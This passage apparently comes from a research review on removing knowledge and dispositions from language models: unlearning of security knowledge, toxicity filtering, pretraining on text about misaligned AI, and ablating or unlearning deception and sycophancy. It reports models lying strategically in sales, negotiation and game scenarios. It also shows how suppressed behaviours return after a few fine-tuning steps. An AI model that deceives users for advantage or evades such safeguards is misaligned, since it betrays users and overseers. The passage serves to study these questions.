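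Tidy neurons are more useful for checking a removal than for carrying one out. Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the computer-security part of WMDP. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The details below come from a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the models scored close to chance when they had to pick a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By that test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before.

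Analysis of the neurons showed how the methods hid answers. Some methods had in effect installed a trigger, so that text about computer security scrambled the model's internal activity. Others let the model work out the answer in its middle layers but blocked it near the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again.

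The few dozen neurons blocked the model from using the knowledge, which could be spread over any number of other neurons. So how easily researchers can undo an unlearning method doesn't show how compactly a model stores what the method was supposed to remove.

How far developers could narrow a model may depend on where its generality comes from, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If it comes from a very large collection of separate circuits, each for its own kind of task, developers could in principle keep the circuits they want and discard the others. If it comes from something closer to a single algorithm that the model applies to everything, a narrow model as strong as a general one may not be possible. The slope calculations have their own set of influential documents, which looks more like separate circuits. But code influenced every kind of mathematics that Ruis and colleagues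 tried, which is at least a hint of a single algorithm.

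## Toxic language: filtering out a disposition

A developer who wanted a model that does not deceive or manipulate people might start by filtering deceptive and manipulative text out of its training data. This filtering would aim to remove a disposition, and the closest experiments are on toxic language, meaning abusive or hateful text.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) published a set of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations from a model. Later studies still use the set as a test. They found that further pretraining made a model less toxic when it wrote unprompted, but that prompts could still elicit toxic text. They asked whether a model can ever fully forget the toxic text in its pretraining data. The obvious remedy is to leave that text out of the data.

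### Training on only the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this remedy in *Safety Pretraining* on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web document for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. They trained one model on all the documents and another only on those that scored 0. Both models then received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this tuning, both refused nearly every harmful request on the standard tests.

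The models differed only after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning even on harmless data like this can weaken safety training. The model trained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, and the one trained on the safest text with 43.8 per cent. Their average scores on general tests were almost identical, at 42.8 and 42.7 per cent, so a loss of general ability does not explain the gap.

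Adding new kinds of text to the safe documents worked better. Compliance fell to 33.6 per cent when the researchers included moderately harmful documents that a language model had rewritten to explain their dangers. It fell to 25.1 per cent when they also added dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst documents, and to 20.0 per cent with articles that draw moral lessons from the same material. The best result, about 8 per cent, also relied on a warning marker that the researchers scattered through harmful passages during pretraining. During generation, a search procedure steered the model away from text likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning left compliance at about 30 per cent.

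Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. A five-point gap between two models is weak evidence that filtering does harm, but better evidence that it does not help much. The larger improvements came from documents that demonstrate or explain good behaviour, so these improvements do not show that exposure to bad text is useful in itself.

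### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues tested exposure more directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, and they trained two models at each level.

As the share rose to 20 per cent, the uncorrected models became more toxic but also easier to correct. The main correction was a steering vector. The researchers found the 30 attention heads whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted that activity in the harmless direction while the model wrote. They also tried preference training, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. An automated service rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

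| Model and correction | Toxicity on ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no correction | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no correction | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
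| Clean data, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model on both tests, with nearly the same loss in general prediction. With heavier steering, its advantage on the second test disappeared. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity and loss as strong steering of the clean model. The 4chan text also helped preference training a good deal but hardly helped ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10 per cent made steering less effective, though it still worked better than on the clean model.

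Li and colleagues explain this by the way a network represents rare concepts. Suppose each concept $i$ corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in the model's internal activity. They define the concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

This is a narrower sense of entanglement than shared data or weights. If a network has to fit $N$ concepts into $M$ dimensions, and $N$ is larger than $M$, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. The largest overlap must be at least

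$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}.$$

In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the minimum possible entanglement is about 0.43, and typical entanglement was about 0.8. Concepts that were rare in the training data started out more entangled, and their entanglement fell toward the average as the researchers added examples. Steering along a highly entangled direction disturbs the concepts that overlap with it. In the language models, classifiers that detected toxicity from single attention heads were on average about one percentage point more accurate when 25 per cent of the training data was 4chan text than when none was, and more heads gave especially accurate results.

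If the explanation is right, filtering out deceptive text could leave a model with a concept of deception that is poorly separated from other concepts, which would make it harder to stop the model from lying by steering. But the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The amount of clean text stayed fixed, so models trained on more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, and 4chan differs from ordinary web pages in slang and subject as well as in abuse.

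### Unlearning toxicity in a finished model

Unlearning methods designed for dangerous knowledge also do poorly on toxicity. In May 2026, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* compared unlearning of the two in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. For dangerous knowledge, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau modified RMU to control the direction of the model's internal activity instead of its exact position, and to adjust the balance between forgetting and retaining automatically during training. The same approach reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent.

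They then designed a separate method for toxicity. At each of several layers, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text, which gave them a toxicity direction $w_i$ for layer $i$. If $h_i(x)$ is the activity at that layer on the last token of a toxic text $x$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\left[\sum_{i\in I}\big(h_i(x)\cdot w_i\big)^2\right],$$

which is zero when the activity has no component along the toxicity direction at any chosen layer. The set $I$ contained nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24 per cent.

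Changing several layers mattered because the toxicity direction differs between layers. In the Llama model, the directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. Changing only one or two layers hardly reduced toxicity.

The researchers also scored each model by multiplying how much it had forgotten by how much of its above-chance MMLU performance it had kept. For toxicity, the new method raised the score from 0.34 to 0.43 in Llama, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 in the other three models. The method for dangerous knowledge raised Mistral's score from 0.28 to 0.43 but cut Llama's from 0.29 to zero, presumably because it reduced Llama's MMLU performance to chance. A developer would therefore have to check either method on each new model.

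The study supports using different methods for knowledge and for toxicity, but it does not report how the multi-layer method performs on dangerous knowledge, so that method might be stronger on both. It also does not report a relearning test. There is some reason to expect that the method suppresses toxicity rather than removing it. The study cites 2024 work by Andrew Lee and others in which preference training left the components that promote toxic text largely in place and made small changes that bypassed them.

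### Text about misbehaving AI systems

Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being turned off. A model might learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varying only the text about AI.

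A keyword filter removed about 9 per cent of one model's pretraining documents, including technical discussion of AI and fiction about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. For other models, the researchers kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1 per cent of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either badly or well. They asked each model what it would do in thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option, before and after they were trained as assistants on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

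| Text about AI in pretraining | Before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added only in a final 1% of training | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Filtered, with good behaviour added throughout | 4.2% | 10.6% |

Filtering changed the models' default behaviour here, and much of the change remained after assistant training. The filtered model then did about 10 points better than the unfiltered one when told that it was an AI assistant, but only 4 points better without that instruction. Adding good examples helped much more, and filtering made little further difference once they were present. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around these same scenarios, but the improvement was about as large on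 a second set of questions that they had not used to write the documents.

The model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one, much as the 4chan models became easier to correct. But when the bad examples came only at the end, the model stayed worse. Tice and colleagues cannot clearly explain the difference. They also acknowledge that two-option questions measure what a model says an AI would do, and that their models were too weak to be tested as agents.

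The evidence on whether such effects last through more demanding training is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, followed up the work by Tice and colleagues. The effects tended to disappear when OpenAI trained its models to reason, and realistic tests showed no clear improvement. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI, which suggests that the models benefited mainly from becoming more familiar with the subject.

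Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point where the effect fails. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where both principles led to the same crew. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

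Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect in a smaller model, even though the training decisions were still compatible with both principles. When that model reasoned before answering, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew, which suggests that it kept the knowledge it had gained from the documents but lost the preference.

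### Precise facts, loose dispositions and planning

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference with the proposal mentioned earlier, that filtering gives lasting protection against precise facts found in few documents but not against dispositions. On this view, exposure to bad examples may help a model avoid bad behaviour, but exposure to facts about viruses has no such benefit.

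They checked the second half of the proposal on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one filtered for toxic and harmful text and one not. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was also considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected the models much better than filtering did.

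The charter experiment fits the proposal well, because a few examples can make a model prefer one of two behaviours if it can already do both. The filtering results from Tice and colleagues fit only if the proposal concerns durable safeguards and allows filtering to change a default. The researchers also found that adding good examples in pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Changes to the default therefore offer little protection against someone who retrains the model.

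The proposal combines two conditions, precision and rarity, that may matter separately. Rarity seems to matter even for facts, since filtering whole documents did little to stop Rathi and Radford's models from relearning medicine, which is precise but widely scattered. One could test precision by filtering out a disposition that appears in only a few identifiable documents, such as a habit of praising one invented company. If teaching the filtered model this habit were as hard as reteaching virology to the biology models, the proposal would be wrong about the need for precise knowledge. The comparison would also need similar tests, because a virology exam requires correct answers, while a toxicity test requires only that the model produce an insult.

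Planning, unlike toxicity, depends on an ability that filtering might remove. A model that tries to insult someone will usually succeed, whereas one that tries to carry out a long plan may fail for lack of skill. But a developer would have to find the text that teaches planning, and planning is neither precise nor rare in the way that filtering seems to require.

Persuasion is partly a disposition and partly a skill. Willingness to manipulate people resembles toxicity, and a little fine-tuning could probably restore it after filtering. The skill is working out which argument will move a particular person, and a model could learn much of it from novels, advice columns and ordinary conversation, which a filter for manipulative text would not catch. Filtering might also make the model worse at recognising manipulation, since Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic language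 were better at detecting it.

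## Lying: switching it off inside a model

Lying, like persuasion, is partly a disposition and partly a skill. Several groups have tried to remove it from trained models directly, without filtering any documents. Most have worked on lies that the prompt asks for, since researchers can produce thousands of these on demand. The more worrying lies are those a model tells unprompted because they serve a goal, such as closing a sale or hiding a mistake.

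### What a lie requires

To tell a lie of either kind, a model has to know the truth, because otherwise it is just mistaken, and it has to invent a plausible alternative. To fool a specific listener, it also has to keep track of what that listener believes. An instructed lie about the capital of Australia hardly needs this last ability, because "Sydney" is plausible to almost any listener. A used-car seller hiding a fault needs it much more, because the buyer may have seen the inspection report.

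Honest work needs all of these abilities too. Someone who writes a multiple-choice exam has to invent plausible wrong answers, and a teacher has to notice what a pupil wrongly believes. The only part specific to lying may be a switch that puts these abilities to use in certain situations. "Removing deception" can therefore mean removing an ability or only disconnecting the switch, and most of the experiments below do not distinguish the two.

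If instructed lies and uninstructed, goal-driven lies used separate mechanisms, experiments on the first would reveal little about the second. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. For each kind, Luikham subtracted the model's average internal activity on honest answers from its average on deceptive ones to get a direction for deception. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Steering against the instructed direction turned 97 per cent of a small set of uninstructed fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35 per cent for random directions.

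The overlap is only partial, however. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16 per cent of the uninstructed fabrications. Success with instructed lies is some evidence that a method will work on uninstructed ones, but it could still miss many of them.

### Twelve attention heads

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that produce instructed lies. They asked factual questions with and without a request to lie, and defined

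$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}\mid\text{request to lie}), \qquad P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}\mid\text{no request}).$$

The second quantity is ordinary error. The main test used only questions that the model got wrong less than 10 per cent of the time normally and more than 90 per cent of the time when asked to lie.

The model has 1,024 attention heads, too many to test in every combination, so the researchers searched for them one at a time. They switched off each head in turn and kept off the one that reduced lying most. They then looked for the best second head to switch off given the first, and so on. With 12 heads off, lying fell to the level of ordinary error. With 20 off, the effect carried over to longer answers. When asked to make up answers about Jeff Bezos, the original model described a line cook from New Orleans, while the altered one accurately described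 the founder of Amazon.

This shows that instructed lying passes through a bottleneck, but not that the model has lost the ability to lie. A model that never registers the request to lie gets a perfect score by the definition above, and the researchers' tracing makes it a serious possibility that this is what happened. Much of the model's computation happens at a few formatting tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens take in information from the subject of the question, such as "Australia", around layer 10, and from words such as "lie" or "deceive" around layers 11 and 12. The final token receives the result around layer 13. A head that carries the word "lie" forward is necessary for obeying the request but may play no part in inventing a falsehood.

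Huan and colleagues found that switching off the same heads did little harm to truthful answers. But they compared lying only with plain answering, not with following another unusual instruction, so the heads may be used for many kinds of instructions. If the altered model could still give three plausible wrong answers to a quiz question, it would have kept the ability to invent falsehoods. Huan and colleagues did not run this test or retrain the model.

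It does include a partial repeat on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The important layers came somewhat later in that model, and a few heads again had most of the effect. *Representations in Motion* (2026) also found that the most influential heads were concentrated in three neighbouring layers.

Huan and colleagues then tried a gentler method, a steering vector built from pairs of prompts that asked for a lie or for the truth. When the prompt asked for lies, steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Steering towards honesty also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general exam, from 0.613 to 0.594 at half strength and 0.597 at full strength. The researchers suggest that lying may share neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking. But steering towards lying lowered the score further, to 0.571,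 so the drop may come from disturbing the model's activity in any direction. They did not report an MMLU score with the heads switched off.

They also built vectors for particular kinds of lie. One distinguished malicious lies from white lies, and steering against malice cut malicious lies from 56 to 5 per cent of answers. But the model still lied. When told to insult someone who had baked a bad cake, it called the cake "divine". Adding the honesty vector brought it closer to the truth, and it said the cake was "a bit golden brown".

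Their last experiment tested goal-driven lies. A simulated salesperson knew a product's faults, and a simulated buyer had heard a vague rumour about one of them. After three rounds of questions, one judge scored the salesperson's honesty and another gave a sales score for how attractive the product sounded. More honest sellers generally scored lower on sales, whether instructions or steering had made them honest. At the same level of honesty, however, steered sellers scored higher on sales than sellers made honest by instructions alone. In one conversation about a cycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions, steering raised the honesty score from 4 to 7 and the sales score from 3 to 4, so some lies do not help to sell the product.

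### Larger models and uninstructed lies

Switching off heads can also make a model less honest. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked the heads in each model by how differently they behaved when the user was right and when the user was wrong, then ranked them again using isolated true and false statements. The two rankings shared 40 to 87 per cent of their top heads. In seven models, the top heads for sycophancy also overlapped with those for instructed lying, by 25 to 74 per cent.

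Switching off the heads shared by the first two lists in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent. The model still judged isolated statements about as well as before (69 per cent accuracy before, 70 per cent after). Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a claim is wrong, and that the model needs this signal to avoid agreeing with a user who asserts the claim. This does not necessarily contradict Huan and colleagues, who chose heads by a different test in a different model. But a head that is active during a lie may be registering the falsehood, so switching it off could remove a safeguard.

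In Pandey's tests at 70 billion parameters, disabling the shared heads no longer had a reliable effect, probably because other heads could do the same work. Removing the sycophancy direction from the model's activity still had a large effect, raising sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 percentage points. These interventions tested sycophancy rather than instructed lying, so nobody has yet shown that the twelve-head result fails in a large model. They do suggest that a large model is less likely to depend on a small set of heads, which makes deleting a few heads a less promising way to remove lying.

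*The Point of No Return* gives better evidence about goal-driven lies. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters into five situations in which deception gives an advantage: a bluffing card game, a maze whose guide earns money for each instruction, investment advice on commission, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. No prompt included an instruction to deceive.

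The researchers wanted to find the moment when a model settles on deception. They cut its written reasoning off after sentence $k$, generated 50 continuations from there, and recorded the share that ended in deception, $\hat p(k)$. They counted a sentence as a commitment if

$$\hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1) > 0.3.$$

Between 16 and 58 per cent of deceptive transcripts, depending on the model, contained such a jump, usually somewhat past the middle. In the rest, the likelihood of deception presumably rose more gradually or was high from the start.

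Merrill and Srivastava then took a sentence that committed the model to deception and replaced the output of certain heads with their output from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They chose the heads using only the card game, and needed 0.8 to 8.3 per cent of the total. This lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 46 to 75 per cent in the card game and by 31 to 77 per cent in the other four situations. Replacing the same number of random heads usually lowered it by less than 15 per cent, but by about 27 per cent in the 20-billion-parameter model.

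Wording can't easily explain the transfer from a card game to car sales, because lexical cues for commitment hardly transferred between situations. Models therefore seem to have some machinery for deception that they use in different situations. But the experiment gave the heads information from an honest answer rather than deleting anything, and it measured only the probability of one sentence. When the researchers instead let a seven-billion-parameter model write freely and steered the first 50 tokens, deception fell only from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. They expect stronger steering to do better, because the model could return to deception once the steering stopped. In the maze, they also counted any move off the shortest route as deceptive, so some of those moves may have been navigation errors.

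### Features labelled as deception

Other researchers have looked for deception among the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activity. If one feature represented deception, a developer could turn it down. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Llama 3.3 70B, using an adaptation of the hidden-role board game *Secret Hitler*. A scripted transcript placed the model in the sixth round as the secret leader of one side, with the other players demanding to know its allegiance. An honest answer would probably lose the game, and nothing enforced the rule against lying.

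All 38 models that played the main version lied at least once, with each model playing between 2 and 30 trials. The researchers then adjusted more than 100 deception-related features. In a variant with teams of snails and slugs, Llama was the slugs' secret leader and kept claiming to be a snail, even when the researchers set features such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to the minimum or the maximum. The tool itself worked, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

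DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations. The automatic labels may be wrong, in which case the researchers adjusted the wrong features, or the lie may arise from a computation spread over many features, none of which controls it alone. Even accurate labels might not help, because a feature can be labeled "deception" if it responds to text *about* deception, such as a spy novel. A model that falsely claims to be a snail is not writing about deception, so its lie may not depend on that feature. In a related test on a Gemma model, most features with such labels stayed inactive while the model lied.

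*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives some support to the explanation based on labels but does not rule out the other. It reports that classifiers could recognise deception in Gemma-2-27B about as well from sparse autoencoder features as from the raw activity. The features therefore preserve the information, although it could still be spread across a great many of them.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, chose features by their effect rather than by their labels. They gave a four-billion-parameter Qwen model a secret word and instructed it to keep the word hidden. Turning down two features, one for confidentiality and one for obscuring information, made the model reveal the word every time it would otherwise have hidden it.

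That result is weaker than it sounds. Control pairs also made the model reveal the word 45.8 per cent of the time, although they were not neutral because they came from other features on the deception list. Turning the ten most common deception features *up* made the model give away half of the secrets it would have kept. Secret-keeping is easy to disrupt because almost anything that makes the model lose track of the instruction will make it reveal the word. Keeping a secret on request is also very different from strategic lying.

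### Ten rounds of removal

None of these studies retrained the altered model to see whether deception came back. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, did so repeatedly with DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. Kapelko had GPT-4 write 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, then scored each feature $f$ from a sparse autoencoder by

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\text{highest activation of } f \text{ on false statements}}{\text{average activation of } f \text{ on true statements} + \epsilon},$$

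where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each round deleted up to 50 of the highest-scoring features and then retrained the model on the false statements. The overall deception score fell sharply after every deletion and recovered during every retraining. Over ten rounds, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

Kapelko reads this as evidence that deception is spread through the network and entangled with general language ability. The experiment cannot support that conclusion. Most of the rise in perplexity happened while the model was retraining on false statements, and repeated training on 1,000 short statements could easily make a small model worse at everything else, regardless of what was deleted first. Retraining an untouched copy in the same way would have shown how much damage the retraining did alone. Kapelko acknowledges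 that the study also lacks a control in which random features were deleted.

The return of deception is also hard to interpret because, as with multiplication, the retraining itself teaches what the deletion was meant to remove. The deception score measures how features respond to false text, not how often the model lies. It also compares a maximum with an average, so a single odd statement can give a feature a high score. It is doubtful that a model this small knows enough facts to lie about them.

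At first, Kapelko's experiment kept blocking the features identified in the first round, but this failed. Perplexity rose as high as 120 after a single round of retraining. Kapelko concluded that the retraining had changed the model's internal activity so much that the old list of features no longer applied. A developer who removes deception by blocking listed features would therefore have to make a new list whenever the model is trained further.

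### Training a model to deceive less

A developer can also leave the machinery alone and train the model to behave differently. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, used reinforcement learning on conversations in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. They penalised the seller for leaving the buyer with false beliefs. Let $\phi$ list the true features of the house, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ turns. The penalty, which they call belief misalignment, is

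$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\lVert \phi - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0\rVert_1\big),$$

so it is high when the conversation has moved the buyer away from the truth. This catches misleading statements that are literally true, and it matched human ratings of deception better than four other measures did.

After training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.11 on a rescaled measure of belief misalignment, compared with 0.49 for Meta's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. Its reward on the selling task was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss of reward.

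The training changed the model's disposition by discouraging it from misleading buyers, but created no pressure to remove its ability to do so. Abdulhai and colleagues trained it only on house sales and report no test of how easily it could relearn to deceive. The training may even have strengthened the model's ability to track what a buyer believes, because an honest seller also needs that ability to notice and correct misunderstandings.

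Pandey examined what remains inside a model after ordinary training. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share their original weights but were trained differently afterwards. Sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in the older model to 3.5 per cent in the newer one, yet the number of top attention heads shared between sycophancy and judging false statements fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy, reducing it by 93 and 46 per cent. A classifier trained to recognise sycophancy from the models' internal activity still worked about as well on false statements as before.

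The most thorough attempt so far, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), used larger models and directly targeted the switch from truth to lying under pressure. The models were two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a version of Qwen trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Tang and Khanna asked each model the same question in a neutral setting and under pressure. Usually the pressure came from standing instructions to please the user, who then stated a wrong answer. If the model answered correctly in the neutral setting but endorsed the falsehood under pressure, the pair went into the forget set. The model had evidently retained the correct answer in both cases, so the unlearning had to remove the link between the pressure and the lie.

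The obvious method is to train the model to give its neutral answer under pressure as well. This nearly eliminated the lies but had a side effect that MMLU and a mathematics test missed completely. Because the neutral answers had been written without the standing instructions, the model learned to ignore such instructions in general. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. Their remedy, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), adds an acknowledgement $a$ of the pressure to the start of the model's honest reasoning $t$, before the honest answer $y$. For a question $x$ in a pressured context $c$, training minimises

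$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta\big(y,\; a\oplus t \mid x, c\big),$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text. Alongside this, the model practises harmless tasks that depend on standing instructions, such as keeping a secret or writing in a required format. The results for the DeepSeek-trained model show why both parts matter:

| Method | Lies under pressure | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
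|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% |
| Making the lies less probable | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% |
| Training on neutral answers | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% |
| PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% |

In QwQ, PACT reduced lying from 66.6 to 1.0 per cent with similarly little damage. But it made both models less likely to accept a user's suggestion, even a correct one, when they lacked the knowledge to answer. The models could not distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones in these cases, so some drop in acceptance of correct ones was probably unavoidable.

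It is less certain how far the effect extends, because Tang and Khanna ran most of their transfer tests on the simpler method. That method still worked when the pressure was worded differently and when users kept insisting. But when the standing instructions gave the model a persona with a reason to lie, it only about halved the rate of lying, from 44 to 21 per cent in one model and from 35 to 18 per cent in the other.

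Ten training steps on lies about ten questions not used in the unlearning were enough to bring the lying back. PACT's rate of lying, measured by an automatic check for the false claim, rose from 2.9 to 71.8 per cent in QwQ and from 6.8 to 77.7 per cent in the other model. Before any unlearning, the rates had been 71.1 and 63.1 per cent. The same ten examples made the original models lie on only 44 and 31 per cent of the questions they had answered honestly. Those questions were presumably harder to make them lie about, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect from suppression. Simple classifiers also showed that the altered models still represented the pressure, and that a late adjustment counteracted it.

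A hundred steps of further training on honest answers did not accidentally bring the lies back, and the rate stayed almost unchanged in the versions that Tang and Khanna tested. Tang and Khanna also tried simulating an attack during unlearning, again with the simpler method. The resulting models withstood an attack with ten examples, but 25 examples overcame the protection in QwQ. The models also became even less responsive to their instructions.

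### Fiction, fraud and the narrow target

A common objection to removing deception is that falsehoods have many honest uses. A model that could not represent them could not write a novel, play a villain, bluff at cards or argue a case it was assigned. It could not easily assume a false claim to refute it. It might also be poor at spotting fraud, because detecting a false invoice involves working out what the sender wants the reader to believe.

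The reply is that a developer doesn't have to remove any of these abilities, only the mechanism that turns them against the person the model is talking to. Tang and Khanna's results support this reply as far as behaviour is concerned. They gave their models 60 tasks in which the user wants the model to say something false or withhold something, including fiction, role-play, games and arguing an assigned side. The crude method damaged only the ability to keep secrets, and PACT preserved that too.

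But if only lying to users is removed, it is also easy to relearn. A model that can still write a convincing liar in a story can recall the truth, invent an alternative and infer what the other characters believe. Ten examples are enough to make the model use these abilities to answer users' questions again. Removing these abilities too might make lying much harder to relearn, but the model would lose the fiction and probably much else. The experiments with parity tasks also suggest that relearning would be harder, because a network learned a composite skill only when it could practise the component skills too.

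Like RMU, the narrow approach suits only a model that stays on its developer's own computers. Even there, it may fail if the developer later trains the model toward a goal that deception serves, because each successful lie would reward the model for restoring the missing link. The hundred steps of harmless training that left Tang and Khanna's models honest do not test this case, because they never rewarded a lie.

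None of these studies tested whether a model that lies less becomes worse at catching others' lies. The LessWrong commenter mentioned earlier thought that editing a model might separate the two skills where filtering could not. PACT might be a good method to test for this, since it trains the model to notice pressure and resist it. Pandey's experiment on Gemma-2-2B is the closest evidence that careless editing could do harm. Without the shared heads, the model judged isolated claims as well as before, but it accepted most false claims when a user asserted them, which would make it easy to defraud.

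## Modelling other minds and persuading people

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, helps a model both persuade and lie. If a developer could remove it, that one intervention might weaken several kinds of manipulation.

The usual test is a story about a false belief. James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise. While he is out, his wife Linda moves them to a key cabinet. The model is asked where James will look for the keys when he comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because he doesn't know Linda moved them. A model that tracks only where the keys are will answer "the cabinet". In a control version, Linda phones James to tell him about the move, so "the cabinet" becomes the right answer. A model that lost only its ability to track beliefs should fail the first story and still pass the control.

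### A tiny set of weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that matter most for such stories. They scored each weight $\theta_i$ by the average squared gradient of the loss $\ell_k$ on the last token of each of $n$ stories:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

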